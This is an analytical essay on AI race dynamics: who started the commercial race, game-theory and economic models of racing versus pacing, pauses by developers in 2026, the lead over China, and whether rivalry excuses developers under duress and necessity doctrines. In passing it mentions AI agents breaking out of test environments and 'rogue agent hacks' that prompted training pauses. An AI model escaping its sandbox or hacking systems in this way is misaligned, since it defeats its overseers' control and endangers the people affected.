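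Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft launched the new Bing the next day. Gruber (2023) thought the difference was that Microsoft was opening its product to real people. Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* includes a transcript in which Nadella told his audience that "a race starts today". He told an interviewer that he hoped Google would come out and dance, adding "I want people to know that we made them dance" (Fortune, 2023).

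By his own account, Nadella escalated the race. He boasted of making a rival move, so he can hardly cite that move as outside pressure. The following month Sam Schillace, another Microsoft executive, told colleagues in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things they could fix later, because a lead of weeks might decide the winner. In mid-March Microsoft laid off the rest of its Ethics and Society team, though it said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

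Pichai rejected the idea that Microsoft had made him dance. He said that there had "always been competition" and that Google was "still being deliberate where we need to be", according to OnMSFT. The second remark is hard to accept in full, given the story of Bard's review.

### Everyone joins in

Meta released LLaMA, a family of models whose weights researchers could download, in February 2023, according to Brain Drip. In March, Google released Bard, OpenAI launched GPT-4, and Anthropic finally released Claude. NDTV reports Amodei's view that launching Claude earlier could have pushed other companies to release models without proper checks, which they were doing by March anyway. Musk signed a public letter that month calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. In July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

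Anthropic soon caught up with the leading developers. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which by some measures was the most capable AI system then available to the public. People close to the company still disagree about whether it had indicated that it would stay just behind the leaders to avoid speeding up its rivals. Critics told Perrigo that building frontier models added to dangerous competitive pressure, no matter how good Anthropic's safety research was.

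The best-documented complaint about rushed testing concerns OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. A Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal describes testers fitting the checks for catastrophic risk into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. An OpenAI representative said that a week was enough and that the company would have launched an earlier, tested version if the results had been alarming, but conceded that this was "not the best way to do it". Competition may have led OpenAI to choose that date, but the people quoted blamed their leaders.

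### Changing places, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. R1's abilities and low development cost shook financial markets and led to talk of a "Sputnik moment". A commentary in Project Syndicate argued that parity between Chinese and American AI should have surprised nobody, and blamed the American AI industry for much of the policy failure behind it. DeepSeek was following others in technology, but it escalated the race because a cheap and capable Chinese model made it harder for Americans to assume they had a comfortable lead.

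A few weeks later, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone create bioweapons unless it had the right safeguards. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the model was days from release and that pressure on him was already growing. The late warning left Anthropic little time to act without delaying the launch.

Google recovered during 2025, as Bergen and Purnell (2025) described in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’*. By the end of the year, Gemini had driven OpenAI into a "code red" of its own, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Three years after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI was now following Google. But by August 2026, Google had missed three release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro and lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported.

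In 2026 the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic also spread to the stock market. Many advisers expected OpenAI to file first to sell shares, but Anthropic filed on 1 June and OpenAI followed a week later. Altman clashed with his chief financial officer over the timetable and told her to make it work or hire different bankers and lawyers, according to a Reuters report carried by Inside Retail. It's hard to see why safety would require a company to list before its rival, though a company might argue that safety requires it to have money.

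### How fast the race runs

The time between one developer's move and another's response is a rough measure of how closely they watch each other.

| First move | Response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hears of Anthropic's chatbot, November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | About two weeks |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Google changes its plans | 9 days |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Google announces Bard | 68 days |
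| Microsoft launches the new Bing | Google opens Bard to users | 42 days |
| Anthropic files to go public, June 2026 | OpenAI files | 7 days |
| Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | About a week |

A large model takes months to train, so OpenAI can't have built GPT-6.2 Astra in response to a model released about a week earlier. At most, it chose the release date in response. ChatGPT was also based on existing work. Competition over release dates therefore leaves less time for the last stage before release, which includes much of the safety testing. The complaints about Bard and GPT-4o are both about that stage.

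The research group Epoch AI measures progress more directly with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A five-point gain takes a little over four months at the usual rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra drew level within days. The lead can change quickly, and neither company could have been sure in advance that it would still be ahead at the end of the month.

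The cost of competing has grown much faster. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and he expected the cost of a frontier model to reach about $1 billion that year. *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend $895 billion on computing power and OpenAI $750 billion. These commitments cover future spending, so they aren't comparable with the cost of one model, but they show how much revenue each company now needs.

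### Competing accounts of who began it

Hassabis blames ChatGPT for setting off a "ferocious commercial pressure race" that nobody, including OpenAI, was ready for, and says every major laboratory had an equivalent system at the time, according to The Times of India's article *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabi on how ChatGPT 'launch' in November 2022*. In 2024 he said, "I'd rather it would have stayed more of a scientific level" (Axios, *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*, 2024). His account suits Google, which had the most to lose from a new way of searching the internet, but the record supports his main point. Google had kept its chatbots from general release for years, and it abandoned that policy within days of ChatGPT's success. AI Now Institute has also published the judgement that ChatGPT probably pushed others to deploy.

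OpenAI's founders would trace the race back further. They believed Google had bought the best laboratory and much of the talent, and that somebody had to balance it. They were right about Google's position in 2015, but being dominant didn't mean Google was rushing, and OpenAI's founding created competition where Google had faced little.

Both accounts can be right, because they describe different contests. DeepMind started the effort to build AGI inside a well-funded company, and OpenAI made it a contest between laboratories. OpenAI also started the race to release chatbots to the public. Microsoft escalated that race and Google followed, but because Google already had hundreds of millions of users, its entry raised the stakes for everyone else. Anthropic followed into the market in 2023 and was at the front a year later. Reuters puts the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic at the centre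 of the boom, suggesting that it might not have arrived so quickly without that rivalry.

### "Being ahead also accelerates the field"

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei admitted that leading the field also speeds it up, and so came close to accepting that Anthropic has escalated the race. He didn't explain how this happens, but the history suggests a mechanism. OpenAI hurried in 2022 after hearing about Anthropic's chatbot, and was alarmed in 2025 by Gemini's quality. In each case a rival's progress was enough to cause the reaction, whatever the rival intended. A leading company can therefore speed up the others even when it holds back a product, as long as they find out what the product can do.

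Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The best-known example is its decision to withhold Claude in 2022. There is also some evidence that Anthropic has influenced its rivals for the better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar safety policies after Anthropic published its own in 2023, although all three companies now make some of their precautions depend on what competitors do.

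A footnote in the same essay makes the defence harder to assess. Amodei writes there that a company can still set an example when it isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. Anthropic could therefore have stayed a step behind, with less influence but also less acceleration. Amodei compares the world as it is with one in which Anthropic didn't exist. Judging how far Anthropic escalated the race requires a comparison with a world in which it existed but didn't lead. He offers no estimate for that case, and nobody else seems to have a reliable one.

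### Does it matter now who started it?

Competitive pressure is a weaker excuse if the company foresaw and invited it. A supermarket that starts a price war and then cuts wages because "everyone is cutting prices" is complaining about conditions it helped create. OpenAI is in a similar position when it cites competition from Google's chatbots, and so is Microsoft, whose chief executive wanted Google to respond.

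This argument weakens over time, as other people make their own decisions. OpenAI's launch gave Google a reason to hurry, but Google itself decided to remove its reviewers' advice about Bard. By 2026, developers were also making a new decision with each model, and they had far more evidence of danger than anyone had in 2015 or 2022.

The order in which the companies were founded also doesn't settle much about the people who run them, because someone who runs a later company may have helped to build an earlier one. Amodei helped to build GPT-3 at OpenAI before he co-founded its main rival, Anthropic. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, then founded a competitor, Inflection, and now leads AI at Microsoft. Musk invested in DeepMind, helped to found OpenAI because he feared DeepMind, and then started xAI.

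Starting the race also doesn't give a company special power to end it. DeepMind, the oldest of the leading laboratories, was struggling to keep up by August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had the most influence over the pace, and some of the pressure on them came from their own recent choices. If either says in 2027 that it must keep releasing models to pay for its computing power, that need will come from contracts it signed after years of warning about the risks.

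## Do rivals really force the pace?

The rival defence depends on two factual claims, that a developer that slowed down alone would lose too much ground and that its rivals would carry on regardless. Game theory helps to show when both would be true, and economists have built fuller models of the race. OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back in 2026, which provides some direct evidence.

### The two games in numbers

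Developers A and B each choose to race or to pace, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. Each pair of numbers gives the value of an outcome to A and then to B, and higher is better. In the prisoner's dilemma they might be:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by pacing. A's opinion of B makes no difference, because A would race even if it knew that B would pace.

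In the assurance game, each developer values winning alone less than a shared slowdown, perhaps because it thinks a hurried victory could end in disaster:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by copying B, but it has to guess what B will do. Let p be the probability that B paces. On average, pacing gives A 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and racing gives A 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. The two are equal when p is 50%, and A does better by pacing when p is higher.

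Two developers, A and B, who both want to slow down will still race if each thinks the other is less than 50% likely to slow down. Since both race for the same reason, it is more useful to ask which of them could have reassured the other and didn't. A could publish its training plans, let outsiders check them, or slow down first where B can see it. If A does none of these and then complains about B's speed, that speed is partly a reaction to A's own silence.

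The 50% threshold depends on how bad it is for A to pace alone. If pacing alone is worth 0 to A instead of 1, A needs to be two-thirds sure that B will pace too. If it is worth 1.5, one-third is enough, and if it is worth 2, A has nothing to lose by pacing. How much a developer loses by pacing alone is therefore worth measuring.

### Models of the race

Real developers decide how careful to be as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much safety to adopt, which slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how much safety the winner gave up. The main result, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* summarizes it, is that it can be rational for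 each team to cut its safety investment to win.

In this model the danger can grow with the number of teams and with the enmity between them (how much each minds losing to another). More surprisingly, it also grows as teams learn about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close knows that a small cut in safety could win it. This complicates the advice that rivals should reassure each other. Rivals may slow the race by showing that they are working carefully, but showing that their models are good may speed it up, and public leaderboards mostly show how good the models are.

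In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. The paper assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe would harm every firm, whether or not it joined the race.

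When more firms enter, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has become a bad bet for them. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is probably the best theoretical support for the rival defence, because a company could sincerely wish the race didn't exist and still gain nothing by leaving it.

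But another result of the same model counts against the defence. If one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors slow down too, probably because a firm with slower rivals needs less speed to keep the same chance of winning. All of them can end up better off. Each firm's pace therefore depends partly on its own choices, because those choices affect how fast the others go. The difficulty is making the commitment credible. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was roughly this kind of commitment, and its board was able to drop it in February 2026.

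In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when companies release AI, not how they develop it. In their model, two firms each choose whether to release a system now or wait one period. A system may be unsafe and cause a catastrophe, in which case the firm pays for only part of the harm. The firms use similar methods, so their systems carry similar risks. A firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market, but its release also reveals to everyone whether the system is safe. A firm that waits can run more tests, which are informative but imperfect.

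Under some conditions both firms release early, although they would make more money in total by waiting. This race to the bottom becomes more likely as the first mover's advantage grows and as the two systems become more alike. Sometimes it is the only stable outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In other cases it is one of several stable outcomes, and Choi and colleagues call it "FOMO-driven", after the fear of missing out. Those cases resemble the assurance game, since each firm releases early only because it fears the other will.

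Competition can also slow firms down, because each may wait in the hope that the other will release first and discover the dangers at its own expense. As the probability that the systems are unsafe rises, firms in the model go from rushing their releases to waiting too long, and finally to a point where neither would release early, with or without a rival. So when the danger is high enough, rivalry doesn't push firms into an early release, provided they would bear enough of the losses if the system went wrong.

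A firm with no rivals can also release a product too soon. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist's timing matches society's interest only if two ratios are equal: the harm to others relative to the harm the firm pays for, and the benefit to consumers relative to the firm's profit. Suppose a failure would cost others nine times what the firm would pay, while consumers gain only as much as the firm earns. The firm will then tend to release too soon, and a developer in that position can't blame all of its haste on competitors.

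The model is limited by its assumption that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe system. That is harder to do with AI agents that have broken out of a test environment than with a chatbot.

The size of the first mover's advantage is also disputed. Choi and colleagues point to the data early users provide, the trouble of switching products, and the help a good model gives in building the next one. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, reply that users switch easily and that the companies' leaderboard rankings change monthly. They may be right about sales, but the advantage in research looks stronger than it did when they wrote in May. In November the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

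### What happened when developers held back

Four episodes from 2026 give some idea of what restraint costs.

| Episode | What the developer held back | For how long | Where it stood afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Public release of its Mythos model | Nine weeks, until it released a safeguarded version | Top of every major benchmark in June |
| OpenAI, August | Some training, and the release of its Astra model | Two weeks for the training, up to five for the release | Highest score on Epoch AI's index until November |
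| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Highest score on the same index in November |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Not yet known |

Anthropic announced on 7 April that Mythos was too powerful for public release. The model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, some of which had survived decades of human review. Anthropic gave it to only about 50 vetted cybersecurity partners, and on 9 June released Claude Fable 5, a version with guardrails that block high-risk requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* reports that the company had filed to sell shares eight days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Anthropic presumably lost nine weeks of public sales, but investors weren't deterred and no rival overtook it in that time. The most abrupt interruption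 came on 12 June, when the White House barred foreign nationals from using either model and Anthropic had to switch both off for all customers.

Anthropic held back only the release, though. It could still use Mythos internally and train other models, so its research didn't have to slow down. Anthropic also disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had frozen changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which models learn by trial and error) for about a month from April. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work and paused most new product features. Anthropic probably lost more research and product time to these measures than to the limited release, and it still led the field in June.

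OpenAI went further in August by holding back training as well. On 7 August it slowed development of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had a "critical" level of hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. It wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring system also used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Over a year, this continuing cost could well exceed that of a two-week pause.

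OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost many customers because of the delay. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September, and Siddiqui reported that heavy use had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. The pause may even have helped OpenAI keep staff, a benefit that a developer overlooks if it considers only how far it might fall behind its rivals. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that without a pause even more researchers would go.

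It is harder to say whether Anthropic followed OpenAI. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its own safeguards. On 31 August it revealed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after security incidents it had reported in July. The pauses therefore probably overlapped, but Anthropic disclosed its own only afterwards. As with the chatbot it withheld in 2022, Anthropic accepted the disadvantages of holding back without giving OpenAI much reason to expect it to do so.

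Each company had also just suffered its own security incidents, so neither pause is good evidence that one developer's restraint causes another's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' letter instead. She also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Such pacing would provide the verification that players of an assurance game lack.

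The clearest case of one company following another came in September, when Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let in outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Letting evaluators in doesn't slow AI development by itself, so the promise was fairly easy to match. But outside evaluation could make later promises to slow down more credible.

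### The price of six weeks

Anthropic's delay of its next training run is a better test of unilateral restraint because, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. The company may extend the delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

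The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, and were up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85. They had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence about why investors bought, particularly as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated over the weekend. Investors may also have thought the delay too small to matter. Still, the rise doesn't support a chief executive's fear that shareholders would sell at the first sign of caution.

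Altman and Brockman published their own essay the same day, but Lotz reports no matching delay at OpenAI. It is too early to know whether OpenAI will pull ahead, since the postponed model wouldn't have been finished yet even without the delay.

Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks without pre-training, so progress doesn't stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pause delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. He expects a longer delay from Amodei's promise that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones. He estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI took over more and more of AI development, full automation of AI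 research would come about two weeks later.

Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up in the race. If so, 14 days is roughly as long as Anthropic thinks it can wait alone, and it would wait the other 46 to 76 days only if its rivals had to do the same. But Amodei calls the shorter period an experiment and says it may grow, so part of the difference could be ordinary caution about a new rule.

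Together, the episodes suggest that a leading developer can slow down alone for a few weeks with harm it can easily absorb. In the assurance game, that would put the payoff from pacing alone above 1 and lower the confidence a developer needs in its rivals. Nobody has tried a pause of six months or a year, so the evidence doesn't cover one. It is also little guide to how a delay would affect a company in fourth or fifth place, which has fewer customers to lose but less money to carry it through. Developers may well be right that competition rules out a long pause by one company, but their own record in 2026 is evidence against their claim that it rules out a few more weeks of testing before a release.

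### How far ahead of China?

The claim about China needs different evidence because the gap is wider and the stakes are partly military. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The hardware lead is longer. In January he wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

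If Chinese developers gained a full six weeks from Anthropic's delay, they would close between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months. By Lifland's estimate of the delay's real effect, they would close less than 2% of it. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every new model would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, which is a third of a six-month lead or a sixth of a twelve-month one. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back.

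China is a real obstacle to the United States slowing down alone for several years, but a poor reason to refuse a slowdown of several weeks. Amodei wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. But his upper estimate of the lead over China is only one year. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

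In these sums, each day of American delay counts as a day gained by China, which is probably too pessimistic. Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge leaks so quickly in AI that racing ahead often helps competitors catch up. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1 quiet, for example, but DeepSeek and others learned from its release that the approach worked. Anthropic has also documented what it calls industrial-scale copying, in which three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Companies that learn from American models in these ways would have less to learn if American developers slowed down.

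Arbel and Tokson acknowledge exceptions. The makers of the most advanced chip-printing machines have kept their lead for decades because their factories and know-how are hard to copy. A lead in AI could also last if AI systems became so good at improving themselves that the leader's advantage compounded. Arbel and Tokson doubted this in May because technologies usually run into diminishing returns. If Amodei is right that AI is now speeding up its own development, a lead of a few months is worth more than it used to be, and giving it up is riskier. But he also fears that AI capable of preserving such a lead could outrun human control.

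Arbel and Tokson also worry that the idea of a race with China gives developers "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. The timing of releases partly supports that worry. OpenAI and Anthropic respond to each other's releases within days or weeks, while comparable Chinese models tend to arrive some months later. A developer that shortens its safety tests to release a model before an American rival isn't doing so because of China.

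## If the pressure is real, does it excuse?

Suppose a developer really would lose ground to its rivals by slowing down. It could offer this as a justification, arguing that racing was right in the circumstances. It could offer this as an excuse, conceding that racing was wrong but denying that the developer deserves blame. Or it could plead mitigation, accepting some blame, but less than a company would deserve for racing under no pressure.

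Criminal lawyers have worked out the difference between justification and excuse in most detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* gives the example of an intruder who threatens to shoot a householder unless she shoots someone else. She would have no justification for doing it, because the victim's right to life defeats her reasons for saving herself. She may still have the excuse of duress, if nobody could reasonably expect more of a person in her position. Her excuse is that she chose for reasons most people can understand, not that she was unable to think or choose.

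Developers rarely say whether they are offering a justification or an excuse. Anthropic offered a justification in February 2026 when it argued that if it paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. Executives who say that rivals leave them no choice sound more like they are making an excuse. A developer with a justification should do the same again next time, whereas a developer with only an excuse has done something wrong and has reason to change the situation that led to it. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), holds that a competitor's bad conduct is "at best an excuse" for copying it.

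### What duress and necessity require

*Defences* (2018), the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, sets out when duress excuses a crime. The defendant must have had good cause to fear death or serious injury, and the jury asks whether a "sober person of reasonable firmness" would have done the same. Defendants lose the defence if they could have escaped the threat, such as by going to the police, or if they joined a gang and should have foreseen the violence that followed. Duress is never a defence to murder.

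The defence of necessity covers dangerous circumstances. English judges have approved a definition by the Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen, including in a case about separating conjoined twins. Under his definition, the defendant must have acted only to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil to himself or to people he was bound to protect. He must have done no more than was reasonably necessary, and the evil he inflicted must not be out of proportion to the one he avoided.

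English courts now mostly treat necessity and "duress of circumstances" as the same thing. According to the High Court of Australia, a defendant relying on that doctrine doesn't have to show that anyone threatened him. Rivalry in AI fits this doctrine better than ordinary duress, because Anthropic reacts to OpenAI's model releases, not to an order from OpenAI to race.

Australia's federal code covers more kinds of threat. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *10.2 Duress*, any threatened harm can count as duress, as long as the defendant had no reasonable way to neutralise it and responded reasonably. Sometimes a person must endure the harm instead of committing the offence.

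Racing to build AI isn't a crime, so these rules can't settle whether a developer deserves blame. But judges and legislators developed them in response to many people who said they had no choice, and the rules broadly share four conditions: a grave threat, no reasonable way out, harm that isn't out of proportion to the threat, and a predicament the person didn't create.

### Applying the conditions to a developer

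A developer that slows down may lose market share, funding or its place at the frontier. An English court would not count any of these as a grave threat. Losing some customers would not be enough even under the Australian approach, because companies routinely endure it. Losing funding is more serious, because a company that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power could collapse without it. But its investors chose to risk their money, and its engineers could probably find other jobs.

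A safety-minded developer that fears losing its place at the frontier fears a different sort of harm. Anthropic worries that a company that falls behind can no longer study the most dangerous models or influence its rivals, which leaves the public less safe. This is an argument from necessity, and if it is sound, it is a justification.

The soundness of this argument depends on a comparison of risks. Suppose Anthropic put the chance of a catastrophe at 12% if it dropped back and 10% if it kept up. Keeping up would then remove two percentage points of risk. But if keeping up also made its rivals hurry, and this added three points, dropping back would have been safer. These figures are invented, but a developer that argues this way needs real ones. Stephen's rule against doing more than is necessary also applies. Amodei grants that a company can set an example from behind the leader, so wanting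 to influence rivals might justify staying close to the front but not trying to lead.

One way out is to ask the government for regulation, which is the nearest equivalent of going to the police. The US vice-president thinks the companies have done this, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* (September 2026). Somebody who calls the police when nobody comes still has an excuse. But developers had other options. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts, one of whom believed there were "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics". The expert suggested that developers form a mutual insurance company, owned by the firms it insures, and use it to police one another, set minimum standards and collaborate on safety research. "Very easy" seems too strong, and this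 was one anonymous opinion. Still, Amodei himself believes that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that they have no choices.

The length of the race weakens the excuse too. The English Court of Appeal upheld a judge's refusal to let a jury consider duress because the defendant could have gone to the police at any time over two and a half years. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years ago. Pressure might excuse a decision that executives made within a fortnight, but it is a poorer excuse for a policy they have had years to reconsider.

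In another English case, a loan shark threatened a man and his girlfriend with serious violence unless he repaid a debt, so he robbed several building societies. The court rejected his plea of duress because the loan shark had demanded money but hadn't told him to commit a crime to get it. Investors and customers likewise demand revenue and better models, but they don't demand that a developer fit its tests for catastrophic risk into one week, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

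Proportion is the hardest condition to meet for a developer whose own leaders take the dangers seriously. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of about eight million lives, which is far worse than any loss of sales. However, the lost sales should be weighed only against the risk that this developer's haste adds, which may be far smaller than the total risk from AI.

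The rule about joining gangs is hard to apply to companies, because judges want to discourage people from associating with criminals, whereas starting a company is lawful and often useful. A baker who opens next door to another bakery can still complain about unfair competition. But under the English test, it also matters what the defendant should have foreseen, so OpenAI and Microsoft, which both set out to challenge Google, would do worse than Google. The Australian rule would probably not bar any of them from the defence, because it applies only to people who joined the person threatening them in order to commit that kind of offence.

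### Fear of falling behind

A developer that fails these tests may still deserve less blame than one that raced for no reason. The Judicial Commission of New South Wales, which publishes suggested jury directions, calls duress "a concession to human frailty", but the concession doesn't cover one person's unusual weakness. People must have the strength of character to resist some threats, so it helps to know how much strength people normally have.

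*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence that the pressure is real. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it also built up a risk to the participant, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the experiment. The experiment and an accompanying model suggest that a taste for risk didn't fully explain the unsafe choices, and that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also contributed.

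If ordinary people react to a rival this way, a chief executive who does the same deserves some understanding. But the participants risked their own payoffs, while a developer mostly endangers people who aren't in the race. Companies can also guard against panic better than individuals, because a board can decide months ahead what test result would stop a release.

### Restraint without trust

Business ethics offers a defence that doesn't depend on fear. Dees and Cramton (1991), in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*, ask why people tolerate a house seller who pretends to be in no hurry, but condemn one who hides a serious plumbing fault. Their answer relies on what they call the Mutual Trust Principle: it is unfair to require people to take a significant risk or make a significant sacrifice for others if they have no reasonable grounds to trust that the relevant others would do the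 same. They also consider it unfair if the sacrifice is unlikely to do any good, or would benefit only people who wouldn't make it themselves.

Dees and Cramton think that most people are pragmatists, who behave well as long as they can be reasonably sure that others will too. A developer that would slow down if its rivals did, but can't tell whether they would, is a pragmatist. By this standard, it does nothing wrong by racing, and slowing down alone would be admirable but not morally required.

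This is probably the best version of the rival defence, though Dees and Cramton present the view without endorsing it. On this view, people must also try to create grounds for trust where that is feasible, and may resort to otherwise immoral practices only where it isn't. Bluffing about prices persists because nobody can check what a seller would have accepted, but outsiders can check how long a developer tested a model if the developer lets them in.

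The principle also suits a negotiation better than an AI race. A bluff in a negotiation harms someone who would probably have bluffed too, whereas a careless AI release mostly endangers people who have never competed with the developer. OpenAI's conduct might free Anthropic from some duties to OpenAI, but it is hard to see how it could free Anthropic from its duties to the public.

### The circle of excuses

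If one developer has an excuse, its rivals presumably have the same one. This creates a problem that doesn't arise with the householder and the intruder, set out below for two developers, A and B.

1. Each company's excuse is that the other's racing left it no reasonable alternative.
2. If both excuses succeed, neither company was free to avoid racing.
3. But the pressure on A consists of B's decisions, and the pressure on B consists of A's.
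4. Each company made its decisions freely, since its leaders considered the alternatives and could have picked one.
5. So conduct that nobody was free to avoid consists wholly of free choices.

The conclusion looks absurd, which suggests that at least one of the excuses fails. Because the companies are in the same position, rejecting only one excuse would be arbitrary.

Defenders can reply that the argument uses "free" in two senses. The householder under duress does choose, and her excuse is that nobody could reasonably expect her to choose otherwise. Companies might likewise choose freely while having no reasonable alternative. If two armed strangers meet in a dark corridor and each draws a gun because the other seems to be drawing, both may deserve an excuse, even though each was in danger only because the other was afraid. So both sides can have an excuse, and the argument doesn't show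 that the developers contradict each other. But the strangers had only a second to react. If they met in the same corridor every week for four years and never discussed leaving their guns at home, most people would stop excusing them.

Another reply is that the companies could have avoided the race by acting together, even if neither could have avoided it alone. Each would keep its excuse for racing but would need a separate excuse for failing to act together, and the pressure they put on each other doesn't obviously provide one.

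Defenders can also argue that some of the pressure comes from outside the group of developers. China or investors' demands might excuse the developers, as a storm can excuse two captains whose ships collide. This would be a good defense if the outside pressure were strong enough to explain the pace by itself. But developers attracted much of their investment by promising growth, and they react to one another's releases much faster than to Chinese ones.

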